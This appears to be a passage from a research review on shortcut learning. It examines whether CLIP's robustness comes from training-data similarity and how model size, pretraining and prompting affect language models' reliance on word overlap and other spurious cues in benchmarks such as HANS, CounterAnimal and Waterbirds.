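A simple model with two classes can explain both this result and the one for random subsets. Each dataset has a direction, θ, along which its two classes differ. For a linear classifier trained on that dataset, Nguyen and colleagues derive

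accuracy on test i = Φ(cos(θᵢ, θ) × ρᵢ × k).

Here cos(θᵢ, θ) is the agreement between the direction in the training data and the direction in test i, and ρᵢ is the strength of the signal in test i relative to its noise. The factor k combines everything else, including the number of training examples and the training method. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the product into a proportion. Inverting Φ for two tests and dividing one result by the other cancels k, which leaves the slope of the line that relates them:

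slope = (cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂) / (cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁).

Adding data from the same source therefore moves a classifier along its existing line. Mixing two sources averages their directions, so the new slope falls between the two original slopes. This derivation is only an illustration, because real image networks are not linear and may behave differently.

The same reasoning fits the JANuS results, since adding web images to ImageNet would bring a model closer to the greater robustness of models trained on web data. Adding a source therefore helps when it suits the test better than the old one. Someone who doesn't know what images a model will be used on might still prefer a mixture, because it doesn't give the worst result on any test.

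Variety within each class may make CLIP less sensitive to unbalanced training data. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built training sets of 450,000 LAION images and loosened the filter that matched captions to classes, so that the images within a class became more varied. With the number of images fixed, the accuracy of the resulting CLIP models depended less on how common a class was in training. This is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because it concerns robustness to unbalanced data, not to changed images.

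### How much comes from having seen similar images?

A web collection is likely to contain drawings and paintings, which are rare in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model got about 35% of sketches right when LAION had nothing close to them, and up to 69% when LAION had a duplicate.

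To find out how much this mattered, they started with 200 million LAION images, added ImageNet's training images, and retrained CLIP after removing the LAION images closest to the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. The table shows the effect of removing the matches for one test set at a time.

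| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches. Removing similar images therefore lowered CLIP's effective robustness on that test from about 36 points to about 31.

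This procedure removed close matches but not whole styles, so a sketch of a dog might be gone while millions of sketches of other things remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all the tests were renditions, their term for drawings, paintings and similar images.

For the 2024 experiment, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They then used the classifiers, with a strict threshold, to select LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that are almost all photographs. They trained one CLIP model on this set and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

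The model trained on photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, while the model trained on the random sample scored 39.6%. They scored 39.7% and 37.0% on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8%, so the missing renditions were enough to explain the loss, even though the strict threshold had also excluded many ambiguous images and could have made LAION-Natural less varied in other ways.

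The model trained on photographs reached only about 40% of the accuracy of its counterpart on most rendition tests, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. But models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

However, when the test images were other kinds of photographs, as in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Much of CLIP's success with drawings therefore comes from training on drawings, but its smaller loss on ImageNetV2 does not. The results on drawings also limit what we can infer from CLIP's high shape bias. If CLIP had learned from photographs to recognise objects mainly by outline, the models trained on LAION-Natural should have done much better on drawings.

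### Does robustness mean fewer shortcuts?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that shortcuts may not be the main reason models fail on changed images. They trained new networks to reproduce the output of CLIP and other robust models on ordinary training images, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's output. On tests based on ImageNet, the new networks closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the robust models.

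Zhang and colleagues argue that a copy should inherit any shortcuts in the original's output, so shortcuts can't explain why the copy does worse. They propose that networks also learn features uncorrelated with the label, and that changes in those features disturb the answer. They prove that this can happen in a two-layer network. Their argument against shortcuts is weaker than the proof, because a copy could use a shortcut to imitate the original. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training images, the copy could reproduce the original's output for cows partly by detecting grass.

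CLIP's advantage depends on how the test images change. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, tested 84 CLIP models and 127 other models on ImageNet-X, which labels what is unusual about each picture. They calculated effective robustness separately for ten visual factors. CLIP models did better than the others on six: texture, shape, colour, subcategory, and objects that were unusually large or small. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and followed the same trend as the other models on unusual backgrounds.

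The source of the training images affected these results, but their number did not. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's data, but less robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend. CLIP is therefore more robust to changes in some cues associated with shortcuts, such as texture, but there is no sign of this advantage for background, a standard example of a shortcut.

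### Size, data and background cues in CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal is a set of animal photographs for testing whether CLIP relies on backgrounds, introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). Wang, Lin and colleagues collected the photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

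The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy other CLIP models lose between easy and hard photographs. DataComp and DFN are more strictly filtered collections of captioned web images, and the number after each name is the approximate count of image-caption pairs.

| Image network | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
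| ViT-L/14 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 12.6 | – | – |
| ViT-bigG/14 | – | 10.6 | – | – |

Larger image networks had smaller drops when the training data was the same. On LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 13.5 for the larger ViT-G/14, and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest of the three. Using five times as much LAION data made much less difference, reducing the drop by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Even these reductions may overstate the benefit of more data, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using the errors of a model trained on LAION-400M. Better filtering helped more, reducing the drop for ViT-B/16 from 20.0 points with LAION-2B to 14.4 with DFN-2B, which has about the same number of pairs.

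Wang and colleagues report that larger CLIP models also have higher effective robustness on CounterAnimal, which seems to conflict with the finding that CLIP's size doesn't affect its robustness. The two findings come from different tests, and model size may affect reliance on background cues even if it doesn't affect robustness to the mixture of changes in ImageNetV2.

A smaller drop in accuracy can also come from fewer mistakes of every kind. Trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 misclassified 26.8% of the easy photographs and 46.8% of the hard ones, about 1.7 times as many. ViT-bigG/14 misclassified 12.4% and 23.0%, about 1.9 times as many. The larger model made far fewer mistakes on unusual backgrounds, but its remaining mistakes were no less concentrated there. The supervised ViTs showed the same pattern on ImageNet-X.

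Models trained only on ImageNet often had smaller drops than CLIP models, for example 10.0 points for a ViT-B/16 and 7.7 for a ConvNeXt-L. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP has learned shortcuts of its own from web data. But they chose photographs that a CLIP model did badly on, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since its creators chose photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong.

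*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues can't be the only cause of the drop, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that the groups partly separate easy images from hard ones for reasons other than background. The vultures in the set show how this could happen. The original CLIP model recognised 87.8% of them against the sky and 41.8% in trees. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches.

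Waterbirds avoids this problem because it shows the same birds on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. CLIP therefore uses the background, despite being trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A modified version trained on 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background, but it also used a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data size.

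*From What to How* (2025) measures how reliably CLIP scores real images of a class above distractors, which contain something associated with the class but not the object itself. Larger CLIP models did this more reliably. They were also better at separating the real images from images of unrelated classes, so at least part of the improvement may come from better recognition in general.

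## Do larger language models stop relying on word overlap?

BERT-base and BERT-large allow a cleaner test of the effect of size than most published image models, because they were trained on the same text with the same method. Most of this work uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), rules it out, or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction, and neutral.

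### The HANS test

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is the best-known test of word-overlap shortcuts in NLI. BERT scored 0% on its sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three heuristics. The last column of the table shows how many MNLI training pairs support each heuristic and how many contradict it.

| Heuristic | Assumption | A pair it gets wrong | MNLI pairs for / against |
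|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

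Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. For each, the team wrote five templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any role, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student.

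BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, were nearly always right where the heuristics work, but most of their scores were below 10% where the heuristics fail. BERT did somewhat better on certain templates, getting 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but they make different mistakes from models. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so they don't seem to have used the heuristics.

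BERT-base is large enough to do much better on HANS. It performed very well after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to its training data. The question about size is therefore whether a larger model can learn from MNLI alone what BERT-base learned only with the added pairs.

Comparing one small model with one large one is not enough to show whether larger models stop relying on word overlap, because models of the same size can differ widely by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out pairs, but they scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Scores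 on the other five main HANS categories were fairly stable.

### Size and longer training

Bandel and colleagues compared "base" models of about 110 million parameters with "large" models of about 355 million in two families, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but learned from about ten times as much text. They fine-tuned each model six times and reported the median to reduce the effect of luck. They tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one pass through MNLI and after six. The HEUR score is the gap between the two accuracies, so a lower score means less reliance on the shortcut. The last column is the average of the two accuracies, and guessing would score 50%. For RoBERTa-large after six passes, the paper reports a HEUR score of 4.2, but the accuracies it reports differ by 7.2.

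| Model | Passes | Heuristic right (%) | Heuristic wrong (%) | HEUR | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
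| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 96.0 |

After one pass, the larger model in both families relied less on overlap, by 30 points for BERT and 71 for RoBERTa. Accuracy on MNLI's held-out pairs rose by less than two points in each case, so the usual test would not have shown the change.

Longer training affected BERT's HEUR score even more than size did. Five more passes over the training data lowered BERT-base's score by 75 points, and by then BERT-large was only 4 points better. Judged by HEUR alone, a small model might seem to need only more training.

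But guessing also produces a low HEUR score, and BERT-base still averaged only 52.8% after six passes. BERT-large averaged 75.3%, even though the two models' HEUR scores were nearly the same.

Smaller versions of BERT show the same problem with the measure. After six passes, models with 4, 11 and 41 million parameters had HEUR scores of 94.9, 28.4 and 37.1, so the score doesn't fall steadily with size. All three models averaged between 49% and 53%. Of the five sizes of BERT, only the largest clearly beat guessing.

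Longer training was more useful for RoBERTa-base, whose accuracy rose from 9.7% to 76.8% on the pairs where the heuristic is wrong and barely fell on the others. After six passes, it was nearly as good as RoBERTa-large after one. Judging by parameter counts, those six passes take about twice as much computation as one pass with the large model.

After six passes, RoBERTa-base averaged 35 points more than BERT-base, with about the same number of parameters. RoBERTa's pretraining used more text, more kinds of text and more computation. The comparison can't separate their effects, but it suggests that pretraining matters at least as much as parameter count. Bandel and colleagues also attribute the advantage of larger models to pretraining, because these models were already better at predicting unusual sentences before any fine-tuning.

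A different method also found BERT more dependent on shortcuts than RoBERTa. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and to write a small program to detect each one. It kept the patterns that correlated with a label, then removed each one from example pairs while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and measured whether the classifier became less confident in the associated label. BERT-base depended on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa-base on six. The shortcuts found included overlap and negation. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that influenced BERT. More pretraining seems to have removed some, but not all, shortcuts from a model of this size.

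### Paraphrases and reading comprehension

Size helped much less when the task was to recognise paraphrases. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora and tested them on PAWS, which has pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". ELECTRA, the second model in the table, was pretrained to spot words that another model had replaced.

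| Model | Passes | HEUR, base | HEUR, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| ELECTRA | 6 | 54.4 | 51.7 |

In two of the four comparisons, the larger model had a slightly higher HEUR score but was still more accurate on both kinds of pair. After one pass, for example, ELECTRA-large was 98.4% accurate on pairs where the heuristic is right, compared with 89.3% for ELECTRA-base, and 23.9% accurate where it is wrong, compared with 17.5%. Its HEUR score was higher because it improved more on the pairs where the heuristic is right.

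None of these models came close to solving PAWS. The best, ELECTRA-large after six passes, got 42.0% of the misleading pairs right and 56.6% of all pairs. Since only 28% of the pairs are paraphrases, answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score about 72%.

The pattern was different again on reading comprehension, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The shortcut is to say yes whenever the question shares its words with the passage. Crowd workers rewrote 365 questions so that nearly all of their content words appeared in the passage. ELECTRA's HEUR score after one pass was 37.1 for the base model and 18.1 for the large one. After six passes, the scores were almost the same, at 35.9 and 18.8. When the task was to mark the answer in the passage, longer training slightly increased RoBERTa's reliance on overlap, from 18.9 to 20.2 for the base model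 and from 11.2 to 13.8 for the large one.

The benefit of longer training therefore depends heavily on the task. Increasing model size helps more consistently, but in the paraphrase results, tripling the number of parameters barely reduced reliance on word overlap.

### A 530-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning

Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, has about 1,500 times as many parameters as BERT-large. In 2022 its developers tested it on HANS by few-shot prompting. They put a few solved pairs in the prompt, followed by a new pair, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False" as the next word. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model gets no training on MNLI's lopsided examples.

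GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than chance on HANS, regardless of how many solved pairs the prompt contained. Megatron-Turing reached 70.2% with two solved pairs. Adding more pairs and adjusting for the model's preference for one answer raised this to 78.6%. Accuracy also increased with the amount of pretraining, and GPT-2 was trained on much less text than Megatron-Turing, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

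The developers published accuracies for all 30 templates, using 32 solved pairs per prompt. Averaging them by heuristic gives the following results.

| Heuristic | Heuristic right (%) | Heuristic wrong (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8 | 97.5 | −33.7 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 60.9 | +23.1 |
| Constituent | 76.1 | 70.3 | +5.9 |

Megatron-Turing no longer followed the lexical-overlap heuristic. When the hypothesis rearranged the words of the premise, the model predicted "not entailed" too often. But when the hypothesis copied an unbroken run of words from the premise, the model still tended to predict "entailed". The developers had shifted its decision threshold to correct for its preference for one answer, so the exact differences depend partly on that adjustment.

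Some of the remaining errors are on sentences that people also misread. The model's worst template, at 26%, has premises like "The professors heard the artist performed", which does not mean that the professors heard the artist.

Megatron-Turing's results on passive sentences count against the possibility that it uses a new shortcut, such as "rearranged words mean no entailment". "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", which reverses the order of the two people. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", which keeps the order. A model that relied on word order would get both kinds wrong. Megatron-Turing got 75% of the first kind right and 95% of the second, so it must have made some use of grammar.

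The much larger model, which was not trained on the task, averaged about 81% across all the lexical-overlap pairs. RoBERTa-large, with six passes of fine-tuning, averaged 96%. Greater size therefore removed the usual error without training on the task, but it did not make up for the lack of that training overall.

### Removing the nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer language models alongside fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa. They studied a different shortcut, which uses cues in the hypothesis alone. The people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often used words like "not" and "never" when writing contradictions. A simple classifier that never sees the premise can therefore label 54% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33% by guessing.

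The experimenters deleted every noun from both sentences. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to judge, but the negations are still there. They then calculated how much of its performance above chance each model retained:

retained share = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance).

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, went from 87.8% to 72.8%. Its retained share was (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

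The deletions also pushed some models towards giving the same answer nearly every time. Where possible, the experimenters corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest-scoring answer. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

The comparison dataset was ANLI, which has fewer cues of this kind because its creators asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. The table gives the retained shares.

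| Model | MNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 |

The two OLMo models are the best test of size because they were trained on the same data. The larger has more than four times as many parameters and was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI pairs, yet the two retained almost the same share on MNLI. Both also kept 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI when the words in each sentence were shuffled. Shuffling preserves both word overlap and negations, so a model could use either cue, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test overlap separately.

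Grok 4.7 is the only one of these models that reasons before it answers, and the only one that retained about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This result comes from a single model tested on 400 pairs per task, and its scores lack the correction for favouring one answer.

A model might also do well on damaged MNLI pairs because it remembers the originals from pretraining. To rule this out, the experimenters made 368 new pairs. For most of them, the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses. Of these 368 pairs, 168 imitate MNLI's style and 148 avoid its best-known cues. The other 52 match sentences from the first version of a new Wikipedia article with sentences from its current version. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the experimenters kept only the pairs with undisputed labels.

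When the experimenters removed the nouns, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes the negations, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free pairs. Memory can't explain either result. Grok 4.7 also retained more on the MNLI-style pairs, so reasoning did not eliminate its reliance on the cues. The evidence is weaker because most pairs had only one human label and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

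These results show that models of all sizes can use the cues, but not that they use them in place of better evidence. Once the nouns are gone, a leftover negation may be the best evidence available, and a perfect reader would use it too. With the sentences intact, every model got at least 93% of the cue-free pairs right. A retained share doesn't measure shortcut reliance in the sense of HEUR, because the cue and the right answer never conflict. The equal scores of the two OLMo models therefore don't contradict the finding that BERT-large follows word overlap less than BERT-base.

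### An accidental overlap rule in logic puzzles

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on puzzles that contain a word-overlap shortcut. Each puzzle gives a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the premises make the statement true, false or uncertain. A program builds the puzzles by inserting unrelated everyday sentences into logical forms such as "if x, then y", so knowledge of the world helps little.

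The program introduced the shortcut by accident. When the answer is true or false, the statement is always the argument's conclusion or the negation of that conclusion, so its content appears in the paragraph. The statements for "uncertain" puzzles came from elsewhere. A rule can therefore answer "uncertain" when the statement's content is missing from the paragraph, and otherwise choose between true and false based on negation phrases. With access to the program's labels for the sentences, this rule scores 79.6% without any reasoning, which is higher than seven of the ten models.

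Chen and colleagues scored the models again on two subsets to see how much the shortcut had helped. One has only the true and false puzzles, where noticing the overlap isn't enough to determine the answer. The other has the puzzles for which the rule gives the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy for seven of the models and for people.

| | All puzzles (%) | True or false only (%) | Rule is wrong (%) |
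|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| People | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

On the true and false puzzles, GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, lost the least (3.7 points). On the puzzles that the rule gets wrong, it lost 5.6 points, more than Llama3-8B (2.7) or o1 (4.4). The o1 figure comes from about 20 puzzles, because the team ran that model on only 70. People did better on the puzzles that the rule gets wrong, which suggests that they weren't using it.

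The two Llama models go against the trend with size. Llama3-70B was 7 points more accurate than Llama3-8B overall, but less accurate on both subsets. Its whole advantage came from the "uncertain" puzzles, where it scored 96% and Llama3-8B scored 68%.

The larger Llama's losses on this subset reflect a habit of answering "uncertain" at least as much as a shortcut, so they don't show that it relied more on overlap. It answered "uncertain" to 56% of all puzzles, although that was the right answer for only 35%. The published figures imply that it wrongly answered "uncertain" on about 35% of the true and false puzzles, compared with about 17% for Llama3-8B, 15% for GPT-5.5 and 53% for GPT-4o-mini. The overlap rule would almost never make this mistake, because the content of those statements does appear in the paragraph.

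The other subset has a similar problem. About nine-tenths of the rule's errors are on puzzles whose answer is true or false, where the overlap part of the rule usually works and the negation part fails. JustLogic is good evidence that a model can reach a respectable score without reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether larger models rely less on word overlap.

### What accounts for the different results

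Only the HEUR experiments vary the number of parameters, hold the training data fixed and test on examples where word overlap conflicts with the right answer. They give the most direct evidence for an effect of size, but only for models of up to 355 million parameters. The effect is large for inference and reading comprehension and close to zero for paraphrases. Neither Talman and Chatzikyriakidis nor Chen and colleagues tested models on HANS, so their results can't confirm or overturn the trend for current models.

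Training explains much of the remaining disagreement. Fine-tuning on MNLI rewards a model for using overlap, because pairs that support the overlap heuristic greatly outnumber pairs that contradict it. Megatron-Turing and most of the newer models answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning for the experiment. If they avoid the heuristic, one reason may be that nobody trained them on a narrow dataset where it works so well. A larger model fine-tuned on such a dataset could still learn it, as ELECTRA-large did with the Quora questions.

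## When does greater size leave shortcuts in place or strengthen them?

In the HEUR experiments, larger models usually relied less on word overlap. Several other studies found that larger models kept a shortcut or followed it more closely. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training or prompting and in the shortcuts tested.

### Giving rare groups more weight in training

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples, so a few counterexamples have little influence on it. Researchers often try to correct this by giving examples from rare groups more weight. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether this correction still works in overparameterized networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They trained networks to minimise

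weighted loss = average of (loss on an example / its group's share of the training data).

An example from a group with 1% of the data gets a weight of 100, so every group has the same total weight.

One task was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair in CelebA's photographs. Blonde men are rare in the training data, so gender is a useful but unreliable cue. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the group it classified worst. Making the network up to 96 times wider lowered its average error but raised its worst-group error above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best model was again a fairly small one, with a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

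The proposed explanation is that a large network can use the shortcut for the common groups and memorise the exceptions. A small network can't fit every example. Because the extra weight makes mistakes on blonde men add more to the training loss, the small network does best by learning features that work for all the groups.

A model could use the shortcut and memorise the examples where it fails, or use the intended feature and memorise the examples where that feature is unclear. Suppose the shortcut fails on 300 of 3,000 training examples, while the intended feature is noisy and fails on 500. If training favours solutions that memorise less, it will favour the shortcut, which leaves 200 fewer examples to memorise.

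Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Its inputs are an intended feature, a shortcut feature and a long list of random numbers that differs from example to example, which allows the classifier to memorise individual examples. When such a classifier can fit all its data, training leads to the solution with the smallest coefficients, measured by the sum of their squares. Memorising an example adds to this sum. For some constants a, b and c, a classifier that fits all the data can achieve

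sum of squares with the shortcut ≤ a + b × (number of counterexamples),

while one that uses only the intended feature needs

sum of squares with the intended feature ≥ c × (number of training examples).

The classifier therefore relies on the shortcut when counterexamples are rare enough. The proof covers a case where about one example in 2,000 is a counterexample and the shortcut feature is very precise. In that case, a large enough classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a classifier without the random inputs misclassifies less than a quarter.

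If this explanation is right, making the groups equal in size should remove the harm from overparameterization. The team tested this by discarding images from the larger groups until every group matched the smallest. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, but a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with extra weight on the smaller groups. With balanced groups, larger networks also did better than smaller ones.

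In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT. They used ordinary training, without group weights, and tested the models on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MNLI. Greater size never clearly hurt the worst group. Among pretrained models, it steadily improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MNLI and made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Models that started from random parameters neither improved nor worsened with size.

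Both results can hold because the extra weights mainly help small networks. Once a large network fits every example, it has almost no error left for the weights to multiply. In the linear model, training with or without the weights then produces the same classifier. Sagawa and colleagues also found that networks of every size did badly on the worst group under ordinary training. Greater size therefore removed the benefit of the weights, and the large networks did about as badly as they would have under ordinary training.

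"Size" also meant different things in the two studies. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, a larger model combined the outputs of the same fixed ResNet-18 in more ways, so it received the same information about the birds as a smaller model. The larger pretrained networks in the 2021 study had learned their own features, which may have been better than those of the smaller networks. This would fit the HEUR results, which also came from pretrained models.

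### Cues planted in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added a meaningless cue (a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.") to the examples with one label. They then added the same cue to test examples with a different label, so that a model that follows the cue gets them wrong.

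The table shows results for OPT, a family of language models from Meta, averaged over the four datasets in the study. Three contain reviews and one contains offensive posts.

| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Points lost with planted word | Points lost with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
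| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use planted cues. For the OPT family, this conclusion depends mostly on how the largest model responded to the planted word. The planted sentence had nearly the same effect at every size. The largest model was also more accurate to begin with, so it still scored slightly higher than the smallest model after the planted sentence was added (57.1% versus 54.5%).

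The same study compares two versions of GPT-2, and the larger one lost far more accuracy. But the smaller one had little accuracy to lose, because it scored only about 50% on the ordinary two-choice tests, the same as guessing.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, an open model from Meta, on the HANS sentence pairs with four kinds of prompt. Some prompts included three solved examples from MNLI, and some asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table gives HEUR scores for the lexical-overlap heuristic, calculated from the published accuracies.

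| Prompt | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B | LLaMA2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 36.9 | 56.8 | 26.2 | −3.3 |
| Three examples | −8.8 | 49.0 | 96.4 | −2.6 |
| No examples, step by step | 25.2 | −14.9 | 4.7 | −6.0 |
| Three examples, step by step | 43.2 | 21.0 | 12.0 | −4.7 |

With three examples and no reasoning, reliance on overlap rose steeply with size. The 70-billion-parameter model got every pair right where the heuristic works and only 3.6% right where it fails. It scored 57.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where a constant answer would have scored about 33%, so it wasn't answering "entailment" to everything.

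When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the trend reversed, and the largest LLaMA2 model relied on overlap the least. Its parameters were the same under both prompts, so it could judge many of the misleading pairs correctly, but whether it did depended on the prompt.

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models also rely more on shortcuts when the prompt has no examples, but the overlap scores don't support this. The 13-billion-parameter model scored highest and the 70-billion-parameter model lowest. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, almost never followed the overlap heuristic with any prompt.

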